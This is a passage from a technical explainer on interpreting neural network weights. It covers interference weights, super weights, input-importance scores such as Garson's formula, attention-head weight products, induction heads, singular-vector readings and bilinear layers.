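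Olah and colleagues ran this comparison with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained two networks from different random seeds and plotted each effective connection in one against the same connection in the other. The useful connections were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interfering connections overlapped in size, so we can't simply ignore the small ones.

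Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of an interference weight. The first is the difference between a connection's observed value and its ideal value. The second counts a connection as interference if removing it doesn't increase the error. Both require a lot of computation in large models, because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features. Olah and colleagues describe their note as very preliminary.

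Overlap can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out that the standard account treats all interference as noise, which suits features that are rare and unrelated. If two features often occur together, as rain and wet roads do, a positive overlap lets the network use each to help recover the other. The connection then reflects a correlation in the data, like a weight in Hopfield's network, and deleting it would lose information.

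### Interference in a trained language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a one-layer transformer trained on real text. The model has 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out every effective connection between tokens, positions, features and output scores. There were about 331 million, over a hundred times the number of parameters.

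In one example, the model has to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The last token in the input is "IN", and the next should be "E". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Both ends of this connection are tokens, so a misidentified feature can't explain it. We can read the connection as "IN makes 'utions' more likely", but that doesn't describe anything useful the model has learned.

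The model still gives "E" a higher probability because other connections outweigh the bad one. Turner and colleagues therefore measured a connection's effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the connection. Helpfulness is how much the cross-entropy rises when they ablate the connection, so a harmful connection has a negative score. The connection to "utions" was harmful but only about a thousandth as effective as the strongest ones from "IN". When they ranked the connections from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "E" moved up to second place.

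A feature's largest connections sometimes make sense. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest connections favour pieces of Chinese characters. But another responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words, and its largest connections lead to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking connections by effectiveness instead of size moved the Arabic ones down but left some harmful connections among the helpful ones. The sampled connections were all helpful only at the very top of the effectiveness range.

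Removing the least effective 70 percent of connections raised the model's cross-entropy by only about 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1, but that still leaves tens of millions of connections in a one-layer model. In a random sample, 48 percent of connections helped on average. By another estimate, keeping 90 percent of the total benefit would take 2.4 percent of the connections, or about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original transformer. Turner and colleagues conclude that finding a better set of features is more promising than finding a better filter. Another option is to decompose the weight matrices, though Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the resulting pieces.

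Filters that need less computation also have drawbacks. One method strengthens connections between features that are often active together. *Circuit Insights* warns that the adjusted values can differ greatly from the original ones and depend on the chosen texts, so they no longer reflect the weights alone. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a filter that learns which connections to keep. On a toy model with 128 features, the filtered network had a lower error than the original, which confirms that some of the deleted connections were increasing the error. However, a toy model is a much easier case than a language model.

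### Super weights

Although the network's computation is spread over many weights, some individual weights matter a great deal. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight to zero in Llama-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The model's average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 70 to 35 percent, and it produced gibberish. Its perplexity (e raised to the power of the cross-entropy) on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights instead, some of them larger than this one, raised perplexity only to 6.1.

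Yu and colleagues call these super weights and found between one and six in each model they list. All are in the matrix that maps an MLP layer's hidden units back to the residual stream, usually in an early layer. A super weight multiplies an already large activation to produce an enormous one. The residual stream carries this activation through the later layers at the same position and size, whatever the prompt. A super weight is therefore easy to find from a single input by looking for a spike in both the matrix's input and its output.

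Yu and colleagues also found that without the weight, the model gives much more probability to very common tokens, about twice as much to "the" and ten times as much to a comma. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81 percent, while the altered model's most likely next token was "the", at 9 percent. So the short description "holds down the probability of common tokens" predicts some of the effects of removing the weight. But when they deleted the weight and restored the enormous activation, accuracy recovered only to about 50 percent, so the weight must also act in some other way. Apple, where most of the researchers worked, says that the origin and precise mechanism of super weights need further study.

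A weight can be essential without having a specific meaning. In the horse network, changing the bias from −1.5 to −2.5 turns the output off for every animal, yet the bias doesn't represent any feature of horses. The activation that a super weight produces resembles this bias because it is nearly constant across prompts. Ablating it shows that the rest of the model depends on it, but reveals very little about what the model has learned.

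Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models they removed the largest weights instead and saw no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but because they selected these weights differently, they could have missed super weights in those models. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, gives stronger evidence that some models lack them. He used activation spikes to search several mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLP blocks. Only one, Qwen3-MoE, stopped producing coherent text when he removed the candidates.

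Subramanian and colleagues also tried training only the most important weights, again choosing them by size. On a four-choice test, a model's score fell from 61 percent to about 25 percent, the level of guessing, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices instead raised its score to 64 percent.

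## Scoring inputs by the weights that lead from them

Removing one weight from a dense network often changes almost nothing. Bullinaria gave his pronunciation network about ten times as many hidden units as it needed, and deleting any single unit or connection had very little effect. The total over all the routes from an input to an output may still be informative. Ecologists and engineers have computed such totals since the early 1990s, mostly for small networks with one hidden layer. The inputs to these networks are known quantities, such as water temperature or the frequency of a bus service, so we at least know what the input and output of each route represent.

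### Two ways to add up the routes

Garson published his formula in 1991, in *Interpreting neural network connection weights*. Let wₖᵢ be the weight from input i to hidden unit k, and vₖ the weight from that unit to the output. Garson first gives each input a share of each hidden unit:

sₖᵢ = |wₖᵢ| / Σⱼ |wₖⱼ|

where j runs over all the inputs. He then averages the shares, counting hidden units with large output weights more:

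importance of input i = Σₖ sₖᵢ |vₖ| / Σₖ |vₖ|

The importances add up to 1, so we can read them as percentages. Olden and Jackson proposed a simpler score in 2002, which keeps the signs:

Cᵢ = Σₖ wₖᵢ vₖ

This is the connection-weight method. It adds up routes through the hidden units, using the same calculation that gives the effective connections in the pentagon network.

The two scores can disagree completely. Suppose x₁ reaches two hidden units with weights 2 and 2, x₂ reaches them with weights 1 and −1, and the output weights are 1 and −1. If the hidden units are linear, meaning that they pass on their totals unchanged, the output is

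(2x₁ + x₂) − (2x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂

so x₁ has no effect. Yet x₁ has a two-thirds share of each hidden unit, so Garson's formula gives it two-thirds of the importance. The signed products give 2 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 0 for x₁ and 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2 for x₂, which are exactly the coefficients in the output. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, describe the same fault: two routes with opposite signs should reduce an input's importance, but taking absolute values makes them increase it.

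Researchers also use different formulas under Garson's name. The one above appears in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*. Other versions multiply by the output weight before taking the shares, so each share is |wₖᵢvₖ| / Σⱼ |wₖⱼvₖ|. The output weight then cancels, as *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* shows, so a hidden unit that barely affects the output counts as much as any other.

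If the output weights are kept, rescaling a ReLU unit can change the percentages without changing the function the network computes. Suppose x₁ feeds only unit A, x₂ feeds only unit B, and all four weights are 1. Each input gets 50 percent. If we multiply A's incoming weight by 3 and divide its outgoing weight by 3, the network computes the same function, but x₁ drops to 25 percent. The signed product for x₁ stays at 1. Reordering hidden units or flipping their signs doesn't change it either, so the connection-weight score avoids the main ambiguities of individual weights in a network with one hidden layer.

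### What a ReLU does to the scores

The signed products match the output exactly only because the hidden units were linear. If we give the same two hidden units a ReLU, the scores don't change, but the output does:

| x₁ | Output when x₂ = 1 | Output when x₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 |

Now x₁ controls how much of x₂ gets through. The signed score of x₁ is still 0, so anyone who trusted that score would delete an input that the network depends on.

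The partial derivatives method corrects this by including the slope of each hidden unit's activation function:

∂y/∂xᵢ = Σₖ vₖ f′(hₖ) wₖᵢ

Here y is the output, hₖ is the total input to hidden unit k, and f′ is the slope of the activation function at that total. If every slope is 1, the derivative equals the connection-weight score. In our example, when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the first hidden unit is on and the second is off, so the derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 × 1 × 2 = 2. If x₂ = −1 instead, the second unit is on and the first is off, so the derivative is −2.

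These two derivatives average to zero, so an average alone would hide the effect again. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) describes software that calculates the derivatives for every example in a dataset and reports their average, standard deviation and root mean square. For the two examples above, the root mean square is 2. But the derivatives depend on the inputs, so this method needs data as well as the weights. The Society of Actuaries (2018) similarly warned that importance scores based only on a model's fitted parameters can't show which inputs matter on newer data.

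### Simulations with opposite results

*Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models* (De Oña and Garrido, 2014) reviews attempts to find the best method for scoring inputs. In 2003, Gevrey and colleagues compared several methods on a set of ecological measurements and judged partial derivatives the best. With real measurements, though, nobody knows each input's true importance.

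Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, therefore simulated data from numerical relationships they had chosen. They tested the connection weights method and Gevrey's methods, which included Garson's formula, partial derivatives, adding noise to one input, varying one input while holding the others fixed, and adding or removing inputs one at a time. They compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true one.

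The connection-weight rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true rankings, while the other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. Some of the others identified only the first few important inputs, and the rest identified none. Garson's formula, the method ecologists used most, did worst.

Fischer found the opposite in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables* (2015). He argued that most earlier comparisons shared methodological shortcomings, ran a simulation designed to avoid them, and found Garson's formula preferable to connection weights in every sample.

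Both results may be right for the data used. Signed products work well when each input pushes the output in a consistent direction, but they can miss an input like x₁ in the ReLU network, whose effect changes sign. Garson's shares never cancel, so they would detect x₁, but they also assign importance to inputs that have no effect. Either score can therefore do better in a simulation, depending on the relationships the researcher builds into it and on the definition of importance.

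Reading the weights also has no clear advantage over experimenting with the inputs. De Oña and Garrido cite 2007 work by Kemp and colleagues, who randomly altered a network's inputs and got results as good as those from connection weights.

### Comparing scores with shuffled data

Because training also fits accidental patterns, even an irrelevant input usually gets a score different from zero. Olden and Jackson's randomisation test estimates how large a score can become by accident. Kingston and colleagues used a version with these steps:

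1. Train a network on the real data and record the signed score of each input.
2. Shuffle the target values among the examples, which destroys any real relation between inputs and targets.
3. Train another network on the shuffled data and record its scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Keep an input if its real score is more extreme than 95 percent of its scores from shuffled data.

They applied a similar test to the hidden units, removed whatever failed, retrained the network and repeated the process. At the 95 percent level, each irrelevant input has a 5 percent chance of passing, so an average of 0.6 out of 12 such inputs should pass in a single round.

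To check the procedure, Kingston and colleagues generated a series of numbers in which each value depends on three earlier ones:

xₜ = 0.3xₜ₋₁ − 0.6xₜ₋₄ − 0.5xₜ₋₉ + noise

The network started with the previous 15 values as inputs and five hidden units. The test eventually removed all 12 irrelevant inputs and, because the true relationship is linear, all the hidden units. This took seven rounds with backpropagation and four with a method that searches from many starting points at once. The final weights were close to the true ones. But a network with no hidden units has only one weight per input, much like an ordinary regression, so there were no longer several weights to add up for each input.

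The network left after the first round of the second method is a harder case. It still had all 15 inputs and two hidden units. The table compares some of its scores with those of the final network:

| Input | True weight | Final network | Network after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step back | 0.3 | 0.315 | 0.871 |
| 4 steps back | −0.6 | −0.680 | −1.344 |
| 9 steps back | −0.5 | −0.555 | −0.987 |
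| 12 steps back | 0 | removed | 3.498 |
| 13 steps back | 0 | removed | 3.530 |
| Prediction error | | 0.544 | 0.542 |

The two largest scores in the last column belong to irrelevant inputs, yet the larger network's prediction error is slightly lower than the final network's. Kingston and colleagues conclude that the larger network had learned the wrong relationship, and that they could not have detected this from the prediction error alone.

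Another explanation is that the scores don't reflect how the network uses its inputs. When Kingston and colleagues plotted the outputs of the two networks, the curves almost overlapped, which would be surprising if one network relied heavily on two inputs that the other didn't have. A hidden unit whose total is far from zero lies on the flat part of its S-shaped curve, where even a large weight has little effect, but the connection-weight score still counts that weight in full. Setting the two inputs to their averages and measuring the change in output would help distinguish the explanations, but the paper doesn't report this test.

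### Retraining changes the ranking

De Oña and Garrido tested how much the scores depend on the random starting weights. They used a survey of 858 bus passengers in Granada, who had rated 12 aspects of the service. They trained 1,500 networks of various sizes and compared the 50 that had six hidden units, the size with the lowest average error. These 50 differed only in their starting weights.

With connection weights or partial derivatives, any of the 12 aspects could have a relative importance anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the network. Two methods that alter the inputs gave narrower ranges for some aspects. For example, when the researchers varied one input and held the others fixed, the importance of frequency was always above 70 percent and that of cleanliness always below 50 percent.

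Reordering and sign flips, which may explain some of the differences between NETtalk's runs, can't explain this variation in the connection-weight scores.

Correlated inputs are a likely cause. The horse network could end training with weights of 2 and 0 or of 0 and 2, because hooves and manes always occurred together in its examples. The network has no hidden units, so those weights are also its connection-weight scores, and the feature that scores highest in one case scores zero in the other. Passengers who like one aspect of a bus service probably tend to like others too, so training could likewise give large weights to different ratings in different Granada networks.

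The Granada networks had the same structure and data, but partial derivatives gave the least stable results of the four methods. This makes it doubtful in practice that, as Pizarroso and colleagues claim, a network that predicts precisely enough will have the same derivatives regardless of its structure and training. Survey answers are noisy, so these networks may not have predicted precisely enough, but many datasets in ecology and engineering are noisy too.

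De Oña and Garrido address this by averaging each input's importance over all 50 networks. The four methods then gave similar rankings, with frequency first when they varied one input at a time. The average is useful to a bus company that wants to know what its passengers value, but it doesn't show how any one of the 50 networks uses its inputs.

### Use today and the problem of depth

Both scores are still in use. Beck's *Package 'NeuralNetTools'* provides them as functions for the statistical language R, and RDocumentation (2022) lists 4,867 downloads of the package a month. The package's guide on CRAN, the main archive of R software, warns users not to compare connection-weight scores between models.

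*A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* (2025) uses Garson's formula to rank the two electric currents from which a network estimates the concentrations of two similar chemicals. The paper also prints the network's weights. In the first three hidden units listed for one chemical, the product of the weights is positive along every route from that chemical's own current and negative along every route from the other chemical's current. The network may be subtracting the part of the signal that comes from the other chemical, but Garson's percentages can't show this because the formula uses absolute values.

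*Prediction of thermodynamic properties of aqueous carbohydrates solution* (2025) prints Garson's formula without absolute values on the output weights. In our example with x₁ and x₂, the sum for each input is then zero, so the formula divides by zero.

The units of the inputs also affect the scores. Researchers usually rescale inputs before training, often by dividing each by a measure of its spread, so a weight no longer gives the effect per original unit, such as a degree or a metre. *Normalization Influence* proposes putting these scaling factors back into the scores.

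Some researchers have extended the scores to more layers. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* (2020) adapts Garson's formula to two hidden layers. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* (2024) multiplies weights through the layers of an autoencoder to score genes. It acknowledges that no method of this kind is a gold standard, but genes that earlier studies had linked to blood pressure scored relatively high, which gives the ranking some independent support.

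The connection-weight score multiplies the weight matrices of successive layers into a single matrix, so it treats a deep network as if it had no hidden layers. It leaves out the slopes of the activation functions, which matter more with each added layer. If half the units in each of three ReLU layers are off for a given input, only one route in eight carries a signal, and the signal may take different routes for a different input. In a transformer, attention also varies with the text, so a route from one token to another has no fixed strength.

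A single score per input is also less meaningful in these networks, because the same pixel can show fur in one photograph and sky in another, whereas bus frequency means the same thing for every passenger.

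## Multiplying weight matrices to see what a layer does

In a deep network, the connection-weight score ignores too many nonlinear steps, but a product of just a few neighboring matrices can be more reliable. That product may connect things we can name, such as pixels, tokens or neurons whose role we already know, even when no single matrix does.

### Weights drawn as pictures

Some of the clearest examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier. It is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in the image. Each neuron takes input from a small patch of the previous layer, so the connection between two neurons is a grid of weights, often 5 by 5, with one weight for each position in the patch.

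To read a grid, we first need to label the neurons at both ends. *Visualizing Weights* recommends labeling each neuron with a feature visualization, which is an image adjusted until it strongly activates that neuron.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues studied neurons that respond to curves in a particular orientation. These neurons get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The grid of weights connecting an early curve detector to a late one with the same orientation has positive weights in the shape of the curve, surrounded by weights that are negative or close to zero. The late neuron therefore responds to a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, and the pattern rotates with the orientation of the late neuron.

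These grids are already products of two sets of weights. InceptionV1 passes each layer's output through a narrow bottleneck before the 5-by-5 convolution, and neurons in a bottleneck often respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues skipped the bottleneck by multiplying the weights on either side of it, ignoring the ReLU between them.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this reading by building curve detectors with hand-set weights. On artificial curves of many sizes and orientations, the handmade neurons responded much like the trained ones, although they coped less well with color and texture. The description therefore captures the main computation but leaves out many small weights that nobody has explained. Olah and colleagues also report curve detectors in several other image classifiers, but they call their evidence anecdotal and had not shown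 that the same grids of weights recur.

Ignoring a ReLU can also hide a connection completely. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of a neuron that detects object boundaries, with input from detectors that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. Suppose fine detail on the left excites detector A as much as it inhibits its mirror image, detector B, and A and B excite the boundary neuron equally. The two routes cancel in the product, as they can in the connection-weight score. But the ReLU stops B's output from going below zero, so B can't cancel A's effect, and fine detail on the left still excites the boundary neuron.

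### Two tables for an attention head

Attention heads suit this method better than most layers because no activation function separates their value and output matrices. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al.) works out the products for small transformers without MLP layers.

With no attention layers either, the model would only look up the current token's embedding and turn it into scores for the next token. Its whole computation would be W_U W_E, where W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix. This product is a table with a score for every pair of current and next tokens, such as "Barack" and "Obama".

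Now add a layer with one attention head. Let eₜ be a list with a 1 for the token at position t and 0 for every other token, so that W_E eₜ is that token's embedding. If the head takes a proportion aₜₛ of its information from position s, the scores for the next token are

W_U W_E eₜ + Σₛ aₜₛ (W_U W_O W_V W_E) eₛ

where W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices. The proportions come from applying the softmax to the attention scores, which are

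eₜᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E) eₛ

apart from a constant scale. These formulas leave out biases, normalisation and the encoding of position. With several heads, we add one term for each.

Both products in brackets are tables whose rows and columns correspond to tokens. The query-key table determines how strongly the current token attends to each earlier one. The output-value table determines how attending to an earlier token changes the scores for the next token. The arbitrary choices that make individual weights in a transformer unreadable cancel out in these products. For example, if we rotate the residual stream, W_E and W_V both change, but their product doesn't.

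The following made-up head has learned the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", with other words possibly coming after "keep":

| | Earlier token "keep" | Earlier token "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score if the current token is "in" | 2 | 0 |
| Attention score if the current token is "at" | 2 | 0 |
| Effect on the score of "mind" | 3 | 0 |
| Effect on the score of "bay" | 3 | 0 |

If these are the only two tokens to attend to, the softmax gives "keep" e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 of the attention. After "keep the dog in", the head therefore adds about 0.88 × 3 = 2.6 to the score of "mind", as it should. But it also adds 2.6 to the score of "bay", because the effect of attending to "keep" doesn't depend on the current token. A head that learns both phrases must also favor "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues give this example and often found such mistakes in the tables of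 trained models. They didn't measure how much the mistakes worsened the models' predictions.

We can compare attention scores within a row but not between rows, because adding 5 to both scores for "in" would leave the proportions unchanged. An entry can also be zero because another head already does the same job. And with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare such a model to a huge database, whose contents nobody could keep in mind even though nothing about how it works is mysterious.

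Multiplying the matrices doesn't make the original weights readable, because one weight in W_V can affect every entry of the output-value table. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that researchers doing this kind of work treat weights as parts of larger structures and don't try to explain them one by one.

### Detecting copying from eigenvalues

Elhage and colleagues looked for ways to summarise these tables without reading billions of entries. Many heads seemed to copy, meaning that attending to a token raised the score of that same token. We can check for this using eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a table M is a pattern v that M only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue λ:

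Mv = λv

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "he" and "she", and attending to either raises its own score by 2 and lowers the other's by 1. One eigenvector is (1, −1), which contrasts the two words and has an eigenvalue of 3. The other is (1, 1), which treats them alike and has an eigenvalue of 1. Both eigenvalues are positive, so each pattern strengthens itself. If we reverse the sign of every score change, the eigenvalues become −3 and −1, and the head suppresses whichever token it attends to.

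We can find the eigenvalues for a real vocabulary without building the full table. If a head's values have 64 entries, the table has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, and we can compute them from the 64-by-64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O. A head with random weights should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In a trained one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, which agreed with what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the tables.

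Positive eigenvalues don't prove that every token copies itself. Suppose one token raises its own score by 4 and lowers a second token's by 3, while the second raises the first's by 2 and lowers its own by 1. The eigenvalues, 2 and 1, are both positive even though the second token lowers its own score. The eigenvalues always add up to the total of the tokens' effects on their own scores, here 4 − 1 = 3, so positive eigenvalues show only that a head copies on average.

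### Products that cross two layers

A head in the second layer also receives what first-layer heads have written to the residual stream, so we need longer products to describe it. In one two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found a first-layer head that mostly copied information from the previous token. Several second-layer heads used that information in their keys. The corresponding part of their attention score is

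eₜᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_O′ W_V′ W_E) eₛ₋₁

where the primes mark the first-layer head's matrices. This compares the current token with the token *before* position s. If the table gives high scores to matching tokens, the head attends to whatever followed the current token last time. If its output-value table also copies, the head predicts that the same token will follow again. For example, after "Harry Potter" has appeared once, the head responds to a second "Harry" by raising the score of "Potter".

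Elhage and colleagues call these induction heads. The eigenvalues of both tables were strongly positive for all the induction heads in the model, as this account requires. The researchers then tested the heads on random sequences of tokens repeated several times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with such sequences, but the heads still attended to the right positions. This is unusually good evidence for an interpretation of the weights because the test text was nothing like the training text.

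Longer products become hard to manage. If the first layer has 12 heads, a second-layer head's query can depend on the current token directly or through any of the 12, and so can its key. One head's attention scores therefore involve 13 × 13 = 169 tables. Elhage and colleagues could ignore nearly all of them because only one first-layer head had a significant effect on the second layer's attention. Their models also had no MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer.

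### Reading singular vectors as lists of words

We can also summarise a matrix by splitting it into simple parts. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as

M = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

The input directions vᵢ are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions uᵢ. The matrix M maps an input along vᵢ to an output along uᵢ, scaled by the singular value σᵢ. For an attention head, M is W_O W_V. Multiplying uᵢ by the unembedding gives every token a score, and we can then read the highest-scoring tokens.

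In 2022, researchers tried this on GPT2-medium. In one late attention head, successive lists of words were about writing, recordings, journals and social media. In another, a single direction had words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. The list for the first direction usually contained only very common words. Random matrices produced no such themes, so the unembedding alone can't explain them.

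The researchers also labelled 960 directions from the MLP input matrices by hand, and counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80 percent of its top tokens shared a theme. Few directions in the earliest layers passed, but the proportion rose with depth. The judgements were subjective, and the method didn't work on query-key matrices. The researchers suspected that attention often depends more on grammar than on meaning, in which case a list of similar words would not describe it.

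A readable list may still have little to do with what the model computes. The list for uᵢ shows what the head would write if its input pointed along vᵢ, but the input might rarely do so. Removing a direction is a better test. In GPT2-medium, this changed the scores of related tokens more than unrelated ones, but large effects on the output were hard to produce, apparently because other layers had similar effects.

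The directions can be arbitrary when their singular values are equal. Suppose two directions share a singular value, and one's list is about fire while the other's is about law. We could replace them with "fire plus law" and "fire minus law", adjust the input directions to match, and get exactly the same matrix. If the values are only close, a small change to the weights can mix the directions in a similar way, so we shouldn't expect to find the same ones after retraining. A decomposition also can't have more directions than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can't give each feature its own direction if the model stores more features than that in superposition.

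Looking only at the largest singular values may also miss directions that the model uses. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the singular values of trained transformers with those expected from random matrices, and finds clear differences among the smallest as well as the largest. Where these differences occur, the singular vectors overlap considerably with the main directions in which the activations vary. This suggests that the model uses those directions, though it doesn't show that we can describe them in words.

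Researchers continue to develop the approach. *Beyond Components* splits attention heads and MLP layers into singular directions and finds separate computations within a single head. It checks these on standard tasks, such as identifying the indirect object of a sentence. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies the decomposition to MLP matrices as an alternative to training sparse autoencoders or transcoders. The decomposition takes less computation and keeps the original weights. However, *Visualizing Weights* warns that factors of a weight matrix no longer line up with the activation functions, so we can't follow one singular direction through a ReLU without considering the others.

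### Scoring heads on pairs of words

Instead of looking for themes in lists, we can decide in advance what to look for. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, collected pairs of words for 20 relations, such as countries and their capitals or adjectives and their comparatives. For each head, they use the output-value table to check whether the second word of each pair is among the k tokens that the first word promotes most. The head's score for the relation is the proportion of pairs that pass:

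φ = (number of pairs whose second word is in the top k) / (number of pairs)

For example, suppose the capital is among the top k words that a head promotes for "France" and "Egypt", but not for "Italy" and "Japan". The head scores 0.5 on those four pairs. Elhelo and Geva set k to 10 for most relations and models, and to 25 for the Llama 3.1 models, which have larger vocabularies. They count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 0.15, a threshold they chose partly by comparing trained heads with random ones. They can also find heads that suppress the second word by reversing the signs in the table.

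This procedure doesn't run the model, so they checked its results against what the heads do on text. They gave the model prompts such as "This is a document about England", checked whether each head's output at the last word promoted "London", and correlated the resulting scores with those from the weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.85 for capitals and 0.95 for copying names, but only 0.45 for matching a work to its location. For matching a word to its last letter, it was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could also attend to the rest of the prompt. Context can therefore change what a head does in ways its output-value table doesn't show.

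Elhelo and Geva also removed the highest-scoring heads for a relation and tested the model on questions that require it. They compared this with removing the same number of random heads. In one model, the proportions of correct answers included these:

| Relation | Intact model | Without high-scoring heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
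| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Removing the heads for capitals had almost no effect on control tasks, where the score went from 0.89 to 0.90. Removing those for comparatives did more general damage, lowering the control score from 0.92 to 0.63. These results show that researchers can use the weights to identify heads that matter for a relation. They are weaker evidence about any one head, because the researchers removed up to 150 heads at a time in most models. That is about 15 percent of the 1,024 heads in Pythia 6.9B.

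A list of relations can't cover everything a head does, so Elhelo and Geva also started from the heads themselves. They found the tokens whose embeddings a head enlarges most and looked at what those tokens promote. The language model GPT-4o then described the pattern for 62 percent of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, and people who checked a selection found that the procedure worked reasonably well. One head mapped periods of time to longer ones, such as day to month and month to year.

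But the descriptions depend heavily on which entries we look at. An earlier method took the largest entries in the whole table, which favors tokens with large embeddings. In GPT-2 xl, the entries chosen by the two methods had an average overlap of 0.01, where 1 would mean identical sets. Both sets come from the same weights, so a convincing description of either may cover only a small part of what the head does.

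### Normalisation and missing context

All these token tables treat a word's embedding as the head's input. That is accurate in the first layer, but by the middle of a large model, earlier layers have added a lot to the residual stream. The high correlations for capitals and names suggest that enough of the original word often survives for the approximation to work. For other relations, we would need to include the earlier layers in the product, but we can't multiply through their MLPs' activation functions.

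Normalisation also changes the strength of every entry. Suppose earlier layers leave the "France" part of the stream unchanged but make the whole vector three times as long. Normalisation then divides the "France" part by three, and the head's effect on "Paris" shrinks by the same factor. The order of the tokens that this part promotes stays the same, so rankings are more reliable than exact values. But some components work mainly through normalisation, such as Gurnee and colleagues' neuron in GPT2-medium, and we would have learned almost nothing about that neuron from a list of its top tokens.

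Rotary encoding further complicates query-key tables, because each distance between two tokens has its own table. A single head may also be the wrong unit to study. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, find attention computations that span several heads, so the table for one head would show only part of each computation.

### Layers whose weights multiply exactly

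MLP layers are difficult to read this way because of their activation functions, but a designer can choose a layer that doesn't have one. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the input x and multiplies them:

hₖ = (wₖ · x)(vₖ · x)

Bilinear layers are close to the gated layers in many current language models, except that gated layers first pass one of the two sums through a smooth activation function. Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that bilinear layers would be easier to interpret because we can write everything they compute as a table of weights with three indices, one for the output and two for a pair of inputs.

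If an output adds up the hidden units with weights cₖ, we can collect all its weights in one symmetric matrix:

Q = Σₖ cₖ (wₖvₖᵀ + vₖwₖᵀ) / 2

The output is then exactly xᵀQx. Splitting Q into eigenvectors qᵢ of length 1 gives

output = Σᵢ λᵢ (qᵢ · x)²

so each eigenvector is a pattern in the input that pushes the output up or down, depending on the sign of its eigenvalue.

The hall light needs only one bilinear unit. Let x₁ and x₂ be +1 for a raised switch and −1 for a lowered one. A unit that multiplies them, with an outgoing weight of −1, gives +1 when exactly one switch is up and −1 otherwise. The matrix Q has −½ in its two off-diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, and splitting it gives

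output = ¼ (x₁ − x₂)² − ¼ (x₁ + x₂)²

The first term turns the light on when the switches differ, and the second turns it off when they match. Flipping the signs of both w and v, or tripling one and dividing the other by three, doesn't change Q, so we can read what the layer does without deciding what its hidden unit stands for.

The same decomposition works for a layer with thousands of inputs. If the inputs are pixels, we can display each eigenvector as an image. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) uses this structure to find input features and the interactions between them from the weights, without training an extra network on activations. The features are not necessarily sparse, so many may be active on the same input, which makes a particular output harder to explain briefly. Pearce and colleagues have since used bilinear weights to extract circuits for specific behaviors.

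An exact formula doesn't guarantee readable terms. Eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues can be mixed in the same way as singular vectors, and eigenvectors of Q are always at right angles, unlike features in superposition. The method also applies only to models trained with bilinear layers, and attention and normalisation in those models remain nonlinear. Even without attention and normalisation, depth is a problem because each added layer doubles the number of inputs multiplied together, from two in the first layer to four in the second and 1,024 in the tenth.

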